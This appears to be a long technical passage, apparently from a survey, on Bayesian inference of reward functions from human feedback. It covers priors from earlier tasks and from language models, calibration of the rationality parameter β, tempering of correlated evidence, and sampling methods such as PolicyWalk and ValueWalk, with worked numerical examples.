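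Suppose a coffee robot has already served two people, and both clearly preferred the long route around the carpet. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that finds the distribution of preferences across people that best fits the earlier people and uses it as the prior. Here the best fit is that everyone prefers the long route, which rules out a third person who prefers the short one. A hierarchical prior keeps some uncertainty about the distribution. If it starts out uniform over the share of people who prefer the long route, the third person prefers that route with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. After twenty people who all preferred the long route, the probability for the next person is 0.95. If that person actually prefers the short route, three comparisons that each favor it with a likelihood ratio of 4 will outweigh the prior odds of 21 to 1.

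In simulations with one short demonstration per task, the advantage of the hierarchical prior grew with the number of tasks. A model that assumed a single reward function for all the tasks got slowly worse with more tasks, because it treated real differences in preference as noise. The simulated rewards came from the kind of hierarchy the method assumes, so the gain would probably be smaller for people whose preferences don't fit it.

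Sometimes the earlier reward functions are already known, for example when doctors' notes state the goals of treatment. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use these reward functions to estimate the likelihood, and leave the prior uniform or Gaussian. To judge how probable an action is under a candidate reward function, their method looks at what earlier experts with similar reward functions did in similar situations:

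P(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K(sⱼ, aⱼ) × K′(Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(Rⱼ)

Here, s is the situation and a is the action. K is larger when an earlier situation and action resemble the new ones, and K′ is larger when the earlier expert's reward function resembles the candidate. Suppose two doctors have weights K′ of 0.8 and 0.2, and an action's average similarity K is 0.7 to the first doctor's records and 0.2 to the second's. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. This approach needs no Boltzmann model, because it learns from examples how people with given reward functions behave.

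The researchers compared the kernel method with another Bayesian method that used the same earlier tasks to build an informed prior. In simulated treatment of sepsis, the kernel method produced more consistent results, and did as well or better when it had few demonstrations of the new task. The informed prior had a large variance, which the researchers think made its results erratic. But the experiment is weak evidence against informed priors in general, because the researchers had reduced all the earlier rewards to one mean and one variance, and the two methods computed their posteriors differently.

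Mandyam and colleagues warn that an informed prior can introduce bias or make the system less sensitive to new demonstrations. Moving the earlier evidence into the likelihood doesn't remove the risk of bias. If a candidate is unlike every earlier reward function, the formula's result depends almost entirely on the closest one, however distant. As with the hidden prior in a network's output, more demonstrations don't reduce the resulting error.

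### Priors from language models

A language model can supply a prior before anyone has demonstrated anything. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a scene with 19 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

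The simplest way to use these marks would be to delete the irrelevant numbers. But one wrong mark could then rule out the true reward function. The researchers instead add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = −log P(demonstrations | R) + λ × (average change in R when irrelevant numbers change)

Adding this penalty is equivalent to using a prior proportional to exp(−λ × change). This prior makes reward functions that depend on numbers marked irrelevant less probable, but strong evidence can still support them. In the best cases, the method did 15% better than earlier ways of learning rewards from language and demonstrations, and needed 4.7 times less data.

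A language model can also write a complete reward function. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, treat such a function, r⁰, as a first guess and use comparisons to learn a correction, r′:

R = r⁰ + r′

They derive this from a Gaussian prior centred on r⁰, which makes large corrections less probable than small ones. In the experiments, they replaced the Gaussian penalty with a limit of 1 on the size of the correction. The limit alone acts like a prior that is flat within one unit of r⁰ and zero beyond it. If r⁰ puts one state 3 units above another, the correction can shrink the gap to 1 but not reverse the order. The researchers scaled r⁰ to a standard deviation of 1, so gaps this large should be uncommon.

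The experiments tested three sources for r⁰: a simple handwritten formula, a reward function written by GPT-5, and one learned from 50 demonstrations. In one test, a simulated arm had to press a button while a scripted teacher answered some comparisons incorrectly.

| Source of the first guess | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
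| Handwritten formula | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

All three priors helped, and the language model's was about as good as the handwritten one. The researchers used the best-performing of five GPT-5 reward functions, so a single attempt might do worse. In simulated walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly with the GPT-5 prior than with the handwritten one. Cao and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to describe how a body should move. In a separate test, priors alone reached at most 60% success, so the comparisons were still necessary.

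The researchers also reversed the handwritten formula to reward the opposite of what the task required, and the system still reached 100% success. The correction takes r⁰ as an input, so it could learn that lower values were better. A reversed prior is easier to repair than one that is wrong in scattered places, because the same correction works everywhere. The prior from demonstrations did badly when comparisons were scarce, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of situations it covered.

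Five volunteers later gave 400 comparisons on a window-opening task. Learning was again faster with a prior than without one, but this prior was a handwritten formula. The tests of the GPT-5 prior used only scripted answers.

### Combining words with physical corrections

People often explain a correction as they make it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the words as evidence about the reward function, alongside the physical correction. A driver might steer a simulated car away from a traffic cone and say "Stay away from the cones!" A language model first picks out the features the driver is talking about, then suggests how much each weight should change and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

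The system updates each feature's weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the physical correction changed the feature, and μ is the language model's suggested change. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident. Λ is the precision of the prior around the old weight.

Suppose steering away from the cone changes the distance feature by 0.2, the language model outputs a suggested increase of 1 in that feature's weight, and Λ is 1. With a confidence of 0.8, σ² is about 0.06 and the weight rises by 0.95. With a confidence of 0.2, σ² is about 16 and the weight rises by 0.25. Steering alone would have raised it by 0.2.

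Λ is 1 for features that the language model selects and, with the researchers' settings, one million for all others, so the same steering would raise an unselected feature's weight by 0.0000002. If the language model wrongly ignores a feature, its weight is effectively frozen, as if the designer had deleted the feature. The driver can still fix this with another correction, because the language model selects features again each time.

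In simulated driving, the method recovered the true weights more accurately than learning from steering alone, but the improvement varied a lot between scenes. The table shows normalised mean squared errors.

| Scene | Steering alone | Steering and words | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
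| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

Specific instructions reduced the error most. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.277 with "Be careful" and 0.514 with steering alone. Even the vague warning helped, because the language model's input also included how the steering had changed each feature.

A version that updated only on the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method in simulation, where the phrases matched the robot's features. Real drivers used less precise phrases, such as "move to the right lane", and one told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. In a study with 15 non-experts, the full method had a lower error than either steering alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only version (p = 0.015). This study is better evidence for combining steering and language than the simulations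 are.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A posterior can serve as the next prior without counting any evidence twice, as long as the later feedback is new. If a demonstration shifts the log odds by −0.693 and the system includes it in both the prior and the likelihood, the total shift is −1.386, as if the person had given the demonstration twice. Palan and colleagues avoid this by using the demonstrations only in the prior. In one variant, people also rank their own demonstration against new trajectories. This doesn't count the demonstration twice, because each ranking is new feedback.

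Evidence can also overlap in less obvious ways. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same demonstrations to set the weights and to determine which weights the prior keeps. If someone neglected a feature but happened to treat it consistently, the method may classify that feature as well taught and keep its accidental weight at full confidence.

Hwang and colleagues use demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. If someone says "Stay away" and the demonstration moves away from the table, a language model may expand this to "Stay away from the table". The expanded instruction then determines which features the reward function should depend on, and the system fits that function to the same demonstration. If the person moved away from the table by accident, the accident affects both the choice of features and the fit.

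Abi Nader and colleagues argue that their method avoids double counting because the language model's selection of features affects only the prior. But the language model is also given the change that the steering made to each feature when it suggests μ, so the steering enters the update through both Δ and μ.

In the cone example, this does no harm if the language model only repeats the steering, because with Δ and μ both 0.2, the weight rises by 0.2 at any level of confidence. It can do harm if the language model scales the steering up. The system allows μ to be up to five times as large as Δ, so an accidental change of 0.2 could raise the weight by 0.95 if the language model is confident.

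Hiding the steering from the language model would prevent this, but doing so made the results considerably worse, because phrases such as "Stay away!" are hard to interpret without the steering. A better solution would be to estimate how likely the person is to say those words, given the steering and each candidate reward function. The method's derivation starts from this likelihood, but the researchers replaced it with the suggested change because free-form speech was too difficult to model directly.

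### How much to trust the source

An informed prior should be about as wide as its source's typical error. For a Gaussian prior on one weight, the part of the source's error that remains after n comparisons is:

remaining error = initial error / (1 + n p s²)

Here, s is the prior's standard deviation, and p is the precision that each comparison adds. Suppose a language model suggests a weight of 0.8 when the true weight is 0.2, and p is 5. The last two columns of the table show the system's uncertainty about the weight, which doesn't depend on whether the suggestion is right.

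| Prior | Remaining error after 2 comparisons | Remaining error after 20 | Standard deviation after 2 | Standard deviation after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| s = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With the narrow prior, the system's estimate is confidently wrong after two comparisons and still off by four standard deviations after twenty. The wider prior reduces the uncertainty by about a third after two comparisons, and most of the source's error is gone after twenty. By then it has almost no advantage over a flat prior, so an informed prior of this width is worth building mainly when the person will give only a few answers.

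A designer can estimate a source's typical error by testing it on earlier users whose preferences are well established. If a language model's suggested weights are usually off by 0.3, 0.3 is a sensible value for s. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this test unless someone has checked it against real errors. QuickLAP's update depends on this confidence, and Abi Nader and colleagues leave a formal test of it to future work.

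## Setting the noise level of the feedback

The balance between prior and feedback depends on the assumed noise level as well as the width of the prior. In the Boltzmann model, the rationality parameter β sets this noise level.

Suppose a person repeatedly compares the coffee robot's two routes. One candidate reward function, "carpet", values the long route one unit above the short one, and the other, "speed", does the reverse. Each answer shifts the log odds between them by β times the reward gap. If the prior favours the wrong candidate by 45 to 1, or 3.81 in log odds, the true candidate needs 8 more answers for it than against it to become more probable when β is 0.5, and 4 more when β is 1.

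The table shows what happens when the person's true β is 0.5, so they pick their preferred route 62% of the time. The last column uses a correct prior of 45 to 1 instead of a wrong one.

| Assumed β | Net answers needed | Average comparisons to overturn the wrong prior | Chance that mistakes ever overturn the correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 65 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 33 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 13.5% |
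| 2 | 2 | 8 | 37% |

A system that overestimates β corrects a bad prior sooner, but it also becomes overconfident. Suppose it starts from even odds, assumes a β of 1, and stops asking once one candidate reaches 98%. It will choose the wrong candidate about 12% of the time, rather than the 2% that its threshold implies. A system that underestimates β relies on its prior for too long. With an assumed β of 0.25, 20 or 30 answers will usually leave the initial ranking unchanged.

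### Which error is safer

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) recommends erring toward a low β. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If two options differ in reward by 1, a mistake is 38% likely at a β of 0.5 but only 0.7% likely at a β of 5, so a system that assumes 5 takes the mistake as strong evidence for a wrong reward function.

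They also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any β. Their proof ignores the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the result doesn't hold in general. Suppose someone picks A over B, and A's true reward is 0.1 higher. A candidate reward function that also ranks A first, but with a gap of 0.9, gives that choice a higher likelihood at any finite β above zero.

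The recommendation also relies on a uniform prior. A low β delays confidence without favouring either candidate when the prior odds are even, but it prolongs the error when they are 45 to 1 against the truth. A designer who sets β low for safety should therefore avoid a strong prior unless there is good evidence for it.

### Measuring β for each kind of feedback

Many systems use a β of 1, or some other fixed value, for every kind of feedback. But demonstrations are harder to get right than comparisons, so they often deserve a lower β. Ghosal and colleagues measure β in a calibration phase. They give the person a known reward function, ask for feedback as if it were the person's own, and choose the β that makes the responses most likely. For comparisons that all have the same reward gap, the estimate is:

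β̂ = log( correct answers / wrong answers ) / reward gap

Someone who gets 15 out of 20 right with a gap of 1 has an estimated β of 1.10. The 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so 20 such answers give only a rough estimate.

The researchers tested calibration on simulated people in a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours. A reward function gives each colour a number, and they represented the possible functions with 1,000 points so that they could update every probability exactly. They calibrated β using five responses to each of four known reward functions, then used five more responses to infer an unknown one. The fitted β worked about as well as the true β, and much better than a β of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy.

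Calibration also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. In one test, the simulated people were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme events. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random movement, the robot scored 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for such a person varied more between reward functions, so the calibrated value was less useful later.

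If the robot chooses what to ask, β also affects which questions it asks. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable, but comparisons gave the most when people were noisy. A noisy demonstrator can choose any of a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little, whereas the robot can limit a comparison to two informative ones. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both chose worse questions, partly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. Setting β too low can therefore lead to worse questions even under a uniform prior.

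Seven people then gave comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions, using slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β on four of the functions improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot chose its questions. It made little difference to inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is small and assumes that people can act on preferences someone else has given them. Bobu and colleagues infer β and the reward jointly, which doesn't require people to act on assigned preferences.

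### Counting one smile many times

A correct β doesn't prevent overconfidence if the system counts the same evidence repeatedly. At 30 frames a second, a two-second smile fills 60 frames. Suppose each frame favours one candidate by 1.1 to 1. If the system treats the frames as independent, 40 of them overturn a prior of 45 to 1 against that candidate, and all 60 multiply its odds by about 300, even though they record a single smile.

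The Robotaxi network avoids this problem within each event by giving one output for the whole stretch of video, but a bad mood can still link reactions to separate events. If n signals are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ, treating them as independent multiplies the evidence by:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.9, the 60 frames carry about as much information as 1.1 independent frames. Twenty frowns with a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much as four independent ones.

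Tempering corrects for this by raising the likelihood to a power η:

P(R | F) ∝ P(R) × P(F | R)^η

Raising the likelihood to a power η multiplies the feedback's total log odds by η and leaves the prior unchanged. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes how a power near 0 gives nearly the prior, a power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and powers in between reduce the weight of the feedback. For the n signals with equal pairwise correlation ρ, setting η to 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) exactly corrects the double counting and lowers the smile's odds from 300:1 to about 1.1:1.

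Lowering β has the same effect as tempering when the candidates are opposites, but not in general. Suppose "carpet" prefers the long route by one unit, a rival candidate is indifferent, and β is 4. If the person chooses the long route, the log odds shift by 0.67 towards "carpet". Halving β reduces the shift only to 0.57, because a moderately reliable person would still usually choose the long route. Tempering the likelihood by raising it to the power 0.5 reduces the shift to 0.34. Lowering β suits a person who makes more mistakes, while tempering suits feedback that contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

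Tempering can also limit the damage from a slightly wrong model. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) requires only that the model's data be close to the observed data, and shows that a fractional power approximates the resulting posterior under one measure of closeness. In an example from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), the model assumed equal noise everywhere, but the noise in the data varied. As the data grew, ordinary, untempered Bayesian inference favoured ever more complicated explanations, while a method that learned the power from the data gave encouraging results. A reward learner could face a similar problem if it assumes one β for a person who is careful in some comparisons and careless in others.

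*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes how to choose the power in practice as an open question, and *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) warns that the data may not determine it. One proposal was to simulate data from the posterior and pick a power at which the real data look typical of the simulated data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this fails in a standard linear model with Gaussian noise. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result at every power.

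*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a more direct option, choosing the power that performs best on held-out calibration data. For a reward learner, this data could be reactions to events whose rewards the designer already knows. The designer should hold out all the data from a given person or session, because any power would look good if neighbouring frames of the same smile were split between the fitting data and the held-out data.

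Tempering the likelihood by raising it to a positive power does not change which candidate has the highest likelihood. Under a uniform prior, the MAP estimate therefore stays the same and only the confidence changes. If the feedback favors the wrong candidate, a power below 1 only makes the posterior concentrate on that candidate more slowly.

### What people judge when they compare

Feedback can point the wrong way if the system has misunderstood what people are judging. For comparisons of short clips, most systems assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how much reward the behaviour gives up compared with acting optimally. When actions have predictable results:

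regret = V(start) − ( total reward in the clip + V(end) )

Here V is the total reward that optimal behaviour would collect from a given point onwards. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and the desk is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the desk, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split at any β. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so with β at 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

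The researchers taught people the rewards of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They scaled the rewards separately for each model, which amounts to fitting β. On held-out comparisons, the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. No choice of β closed the modest gap between the two models.

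The inferred reward also depends more on the prior under the total-reward model. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes −1 into +1, so a robot that should hurry to the desk would instead wander around collecting reward. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, so comparing such clips can't distinguish them, and the inference depends on the prior. Under the regret model their predictions can differ, because the change alters which behaviour is optimal.

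Both models led to nearly optimal driving with large sets of human comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with sets of about 18 to 90. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar task.

### When silence is feedback

A person who says nothing may also be giving feedback. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of dog trainers who reward good behaviour with treats but rarely punish. For their dogs, the absence of a treat means that something was wrong, while silence from a trainer who only punishes means that nothing was wrong.

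Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they judge correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one they judge incorrect with probability μ₋:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If ε is 0.2, μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9, silence has a probability of 26% after a correct action and 74% after an incorrect one. Four silences, if independent, are then enough to outweigh a prior of 45 to 1 that the action is correct. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information. If a system assumes that a trainer only rewards when the trainer only punishes, each silence will make its estimate less accurate.

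*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of interpreting feedback from online studies in which people trained a virtual dog to chase rats approaching from twelve directions. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people mostly rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after incorrect ones, and in 93 they usually responded to both. A Bayesian learner that assumed trainers usually respond learned all twelve directions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated praise and punishment as numbers.

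The same Bayesian learner succeeded in only 23% of sessions in a second study, whose participants all came from dog-training forums. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to trainers who seldom punished. Another version, which started from a uniform prior over μ₊ and μ₋ and inferred the trainer's strategy along with the target behaviour, succeeded in 50% of sessions.

The meaning of silence can also change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising good actions as the learner adopts them. A system that learned early to treat silence as criticism would then interpret silence as evidence against the behaviour the trainer wanted.

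### How much a small modelling error can matter

No model of a person is exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. When actions are continuous, they can construct a person for any set of demonstrations who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward function is far from the true one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions, so it can be arbitrarily large if the candidates are far enough apart.

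Suppose a robot tries to infer whether a person is hurried or cautious from how they set a speed dial, and the person sets the dial to 0.7314. The robot's model gives this setting a probability density of 1.2 for hurried people and 0.8 for cautious ones, which favours "hurried" by 3 to 2. But suppose the model misses a habit that makes the density for cautious people 1,000 times higher within a window one millionth wide around that setting. The habit accounts for less than 0.1% of cautious people's choices, yet the correct odds favour "cautious" by 667 to 1.

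Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly where the demonstrations do. They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence compares the person's real behaviour with the assumed behaviour in the situations the person encounters. The result requires both to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with c measuring the strength of the curvature. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. For example, with c at 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.2.

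The researchers found a simple navigation task where the condition fails, so a designer can't assume it holds. In their simulations, however, the reward error grew gradually with the modelling error. They also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a network trained to imitate these people. Each step in this test brought the model closer to real behaviour, but a designer who guesses at a plausible bias may move it further away.

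### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

A system could try to learn from data how people make mistakes, but it would need a further assumption, because a suitable theory of mistakes can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two such assumptions. One version of the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The other was given no rewards and started with a neural network trained to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

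They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. The table shows how much of the achievable reward a robot would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

| Model of the demonstrator | Average over all 12 kinds | Noisy but otherwise unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 8.5% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 90.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.4% |
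| Learned, starting from optimal behaviour | 86.4% | 91.3% |

Assuming that a noisy person was optimal did by far the most damage, as the formula for β predicts. The initial training on optimal behaviour acts like a prior that the person is competent. Without it, the version with no known rewards fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

Learning the biases also introduced error, because the network could only approximate the demonstrator's planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the achievable reward, compared with 86.9% for the version with known rewards. The method needed thousands of demonstrations, which few people could supply, so measuring β and modelling one or two well-documented biases is more practical when feedback is scarce.

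### People who are still learning

All of these methods become less reliable when the person is new to the task, because their early choices partly reflect inexperience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyses a person whose estimates of the rewards gradually approach the true ones and who makes Boltzmann choices based on those estimates. A simple method counts how often the person chooses each option and converts the ratios into reward gaps:

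R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × log( times a was chosen / times b was chosen )

Suppose an experienced person would choose three routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With β at 1, the true reward gap between the best and worst routes is 1.79. If the person's first 30 choices are random, the expected counts give a gap of 1.12 after 100 choices and 1.71 after 1,000. The paper proves that the average error shrinks this way if the person learns quickly enough, although the guarantee is weak for options they rarely choose. A wrong β rescales every inferred gap but leaves the ranking unchanged.

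The paper also considers the case where the system assumes only that a person's average loss per choice eventually falls to zero. The system can then learn which option is best, but not how the others compare. Someone who always takes the long route might value only that route, or might like all the routes equally and have settled on one. The system's ranking of the other routes comes from the prior.

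## Computing the posterior and reading a ranking from it

Once the designer has chosen the candidate reward functions, the prior and the noise level, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but a computer can calculate it exactly only for small problems. Approximations for larger problems restrict the choice of prior or add errors. The designer then has to turn the posterior into a single ranking of outcomes, and different methods can put different outcomes first.

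### Enumerating every candidate

When the list of candidates is short, as with Robotaxi's six rankings, the computer can apply Bayes' rule to each candidate. This works with any prior and adds no approximation error.

For continuous feature weights, the designer can lay a grid over the possible values, as Ghosal and colleagues did with 1,000 points. The true weights may fall between grid points, which adds a rounding error. The grid also grows quickly with the number of features. At ten values per weight, three features need 1,000 points and ten need ten billion.

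Demonstrations require more computation at each point. In a task with many steps, the likelihood of an action depends on its Q-value, the total reward that would follow from the action if the person acted optimally afterwards. The computer has to solve a planning problem to find the Q-values for even one candidate reward function.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

Instead of checking every candidate, a program can draw a random sample from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods do this by wandering among the candidates so that, in the long run, they visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir designed an MCMC method called PolicyWalk for rewards that lie on a grid. It works as follows:

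1. Pick a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If not, update it with a few steps of planning.
4. Move to the new reward function if it has a higher posterior probability. If its probability is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
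5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

If a neighbour is 0.6 times as probable as the current reward function, the program moves there with probability 0.6. It uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it never needs the denominator in Bayes' rule. It can therefore use any prior whose formula is known up to a constant factor, including the Ising prior. Step 3 saves time because neighbouring reward functions usually have the same or nearly the same best policy.

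The program has to run long enough for its starting point to stop affecting the samples. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of steps. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. With β fixed, smaller rewards make the feedback weaker evidence, though Ramachandran and Amir consider the requirement harmless because the designer can scale the rewards back up afterwards. Raising β to compensate makes the bound in the proof grow exponentially with N. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when the feedback shifts the uniform prior by a limited amount.

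Even a long run leaves some random error. Successive samples resemble each other, so researchers count effective samples, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. If two rankings have posterior probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the estimated gap between them is twice its standard error at about 1,200 effective samples.

Stopping too early can also give a wrong answer that looks stable. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which lets the system infer how many reward functions a group of demonstrators has. Given 20 simulated demonstrations from two types of demonstrator, the paper's program sorted all 20 correctly in 500 rounds (134 seconds). A 300-round test with the same settings found three types. Changing the prior to make extra types less likely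 still gave three, so a result can be wrong even if it doesn't change with the prior.

Splitting the work across eight processors made a 100-round run 4.79 times faster, but the score for sorting the demonstrations fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the program merged the processors' results, it counted almost identical reward functions as separate types.

### Faster samplers

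Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of the planning with a method called ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values and works out the rewards from them, which is much easier than the reverse:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. ValueWalk applies the prior to the rewards and the likelihood to the Q-values. It also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes longer moves by using the slope of the posterior. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample.

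| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, drawing 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid would take 68 hours with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. ValueWalk allows the same range of priors, but a prior that is uniform over rewards is generally not uniform over Q-values, so the method includes a correction factor. In practice, leaving out the correction made little difference to the samples. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft.

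The likelihood of a comparison between trajectories can be computed without planning, because it depends only on the total reward of each trajectory. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports drawing tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a consumer laptop. Mandyam and colleagues also avoid repeated planning by estimating the likelihood from earlier tasks.

### Searching for the MAP estimate

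A designer who needs only the MAP estimate can search for it directly. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the likelihood is differentiable almost everywhere. If the prior is too, a program can search for the rewards that maximize the posterior by gradient ascent. Storing policies for reuse made their program 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search may stop at a local maximum, and it doesn't measure uncertainty.

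Choi and Kim also show that several earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms compute MAP estimates, although the algorithms themselves are not Bayesian. Each one looks for rewards that fit the demonstrations well, and some also penalise certain rewards. If f measures the fit, the log posterior has the same form:

log P(R | F) = β f(F, R) + log P(R) + constant

The fit corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior. An algorithm with no penalty has a uniform prior.

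| Algorithm | What counts as a good fit | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | The demonstrations earn almost as much as optimal behaviour | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same, with the shortfall sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a method based on game theory | The learned policy does well against the demonstrator, even on its worst feature | Uniform |
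| Policy matching | The learned policy chooses the same actions as the demonstrator | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | The demonstrations are probable under a maximum entropy model | Uniform |

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed another algorithm for the case where the demonstrator is optimal and the system knows what they would do in every state. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem connects this algorithm to a Laplace prior instead, because both penalise the absolute size of the rewards. A designer who switches between Ng and Russell's two algorithms therefore also changes the prior.

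### Gaussian approximations

The Laplace approximation adds a measure of uncertainty to the MAP estimate. It is not related to the Laplace prior, although both carry the same mathematician's name. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution centred on the MAP estimate:

P(w | F) ≈ Normal(w_MAP, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak. A sharper peak gives a narrower distribution.

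Suppose a person prefers A to B in three comparisons out of three, and the prior on the reward gap is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Laplace approximation gives an average gap of 0.88 and a 13% chance that B is better, compared with exact values of 0.92 and 12%. The approximation is much worse when the posterior has several peaks, because it covers only one. It also needs a prior that is smooth around the posterior's peak. A Laplace prior has a corner at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist, and a bounded uniform prior can put the peak at the edge of the allowed range.

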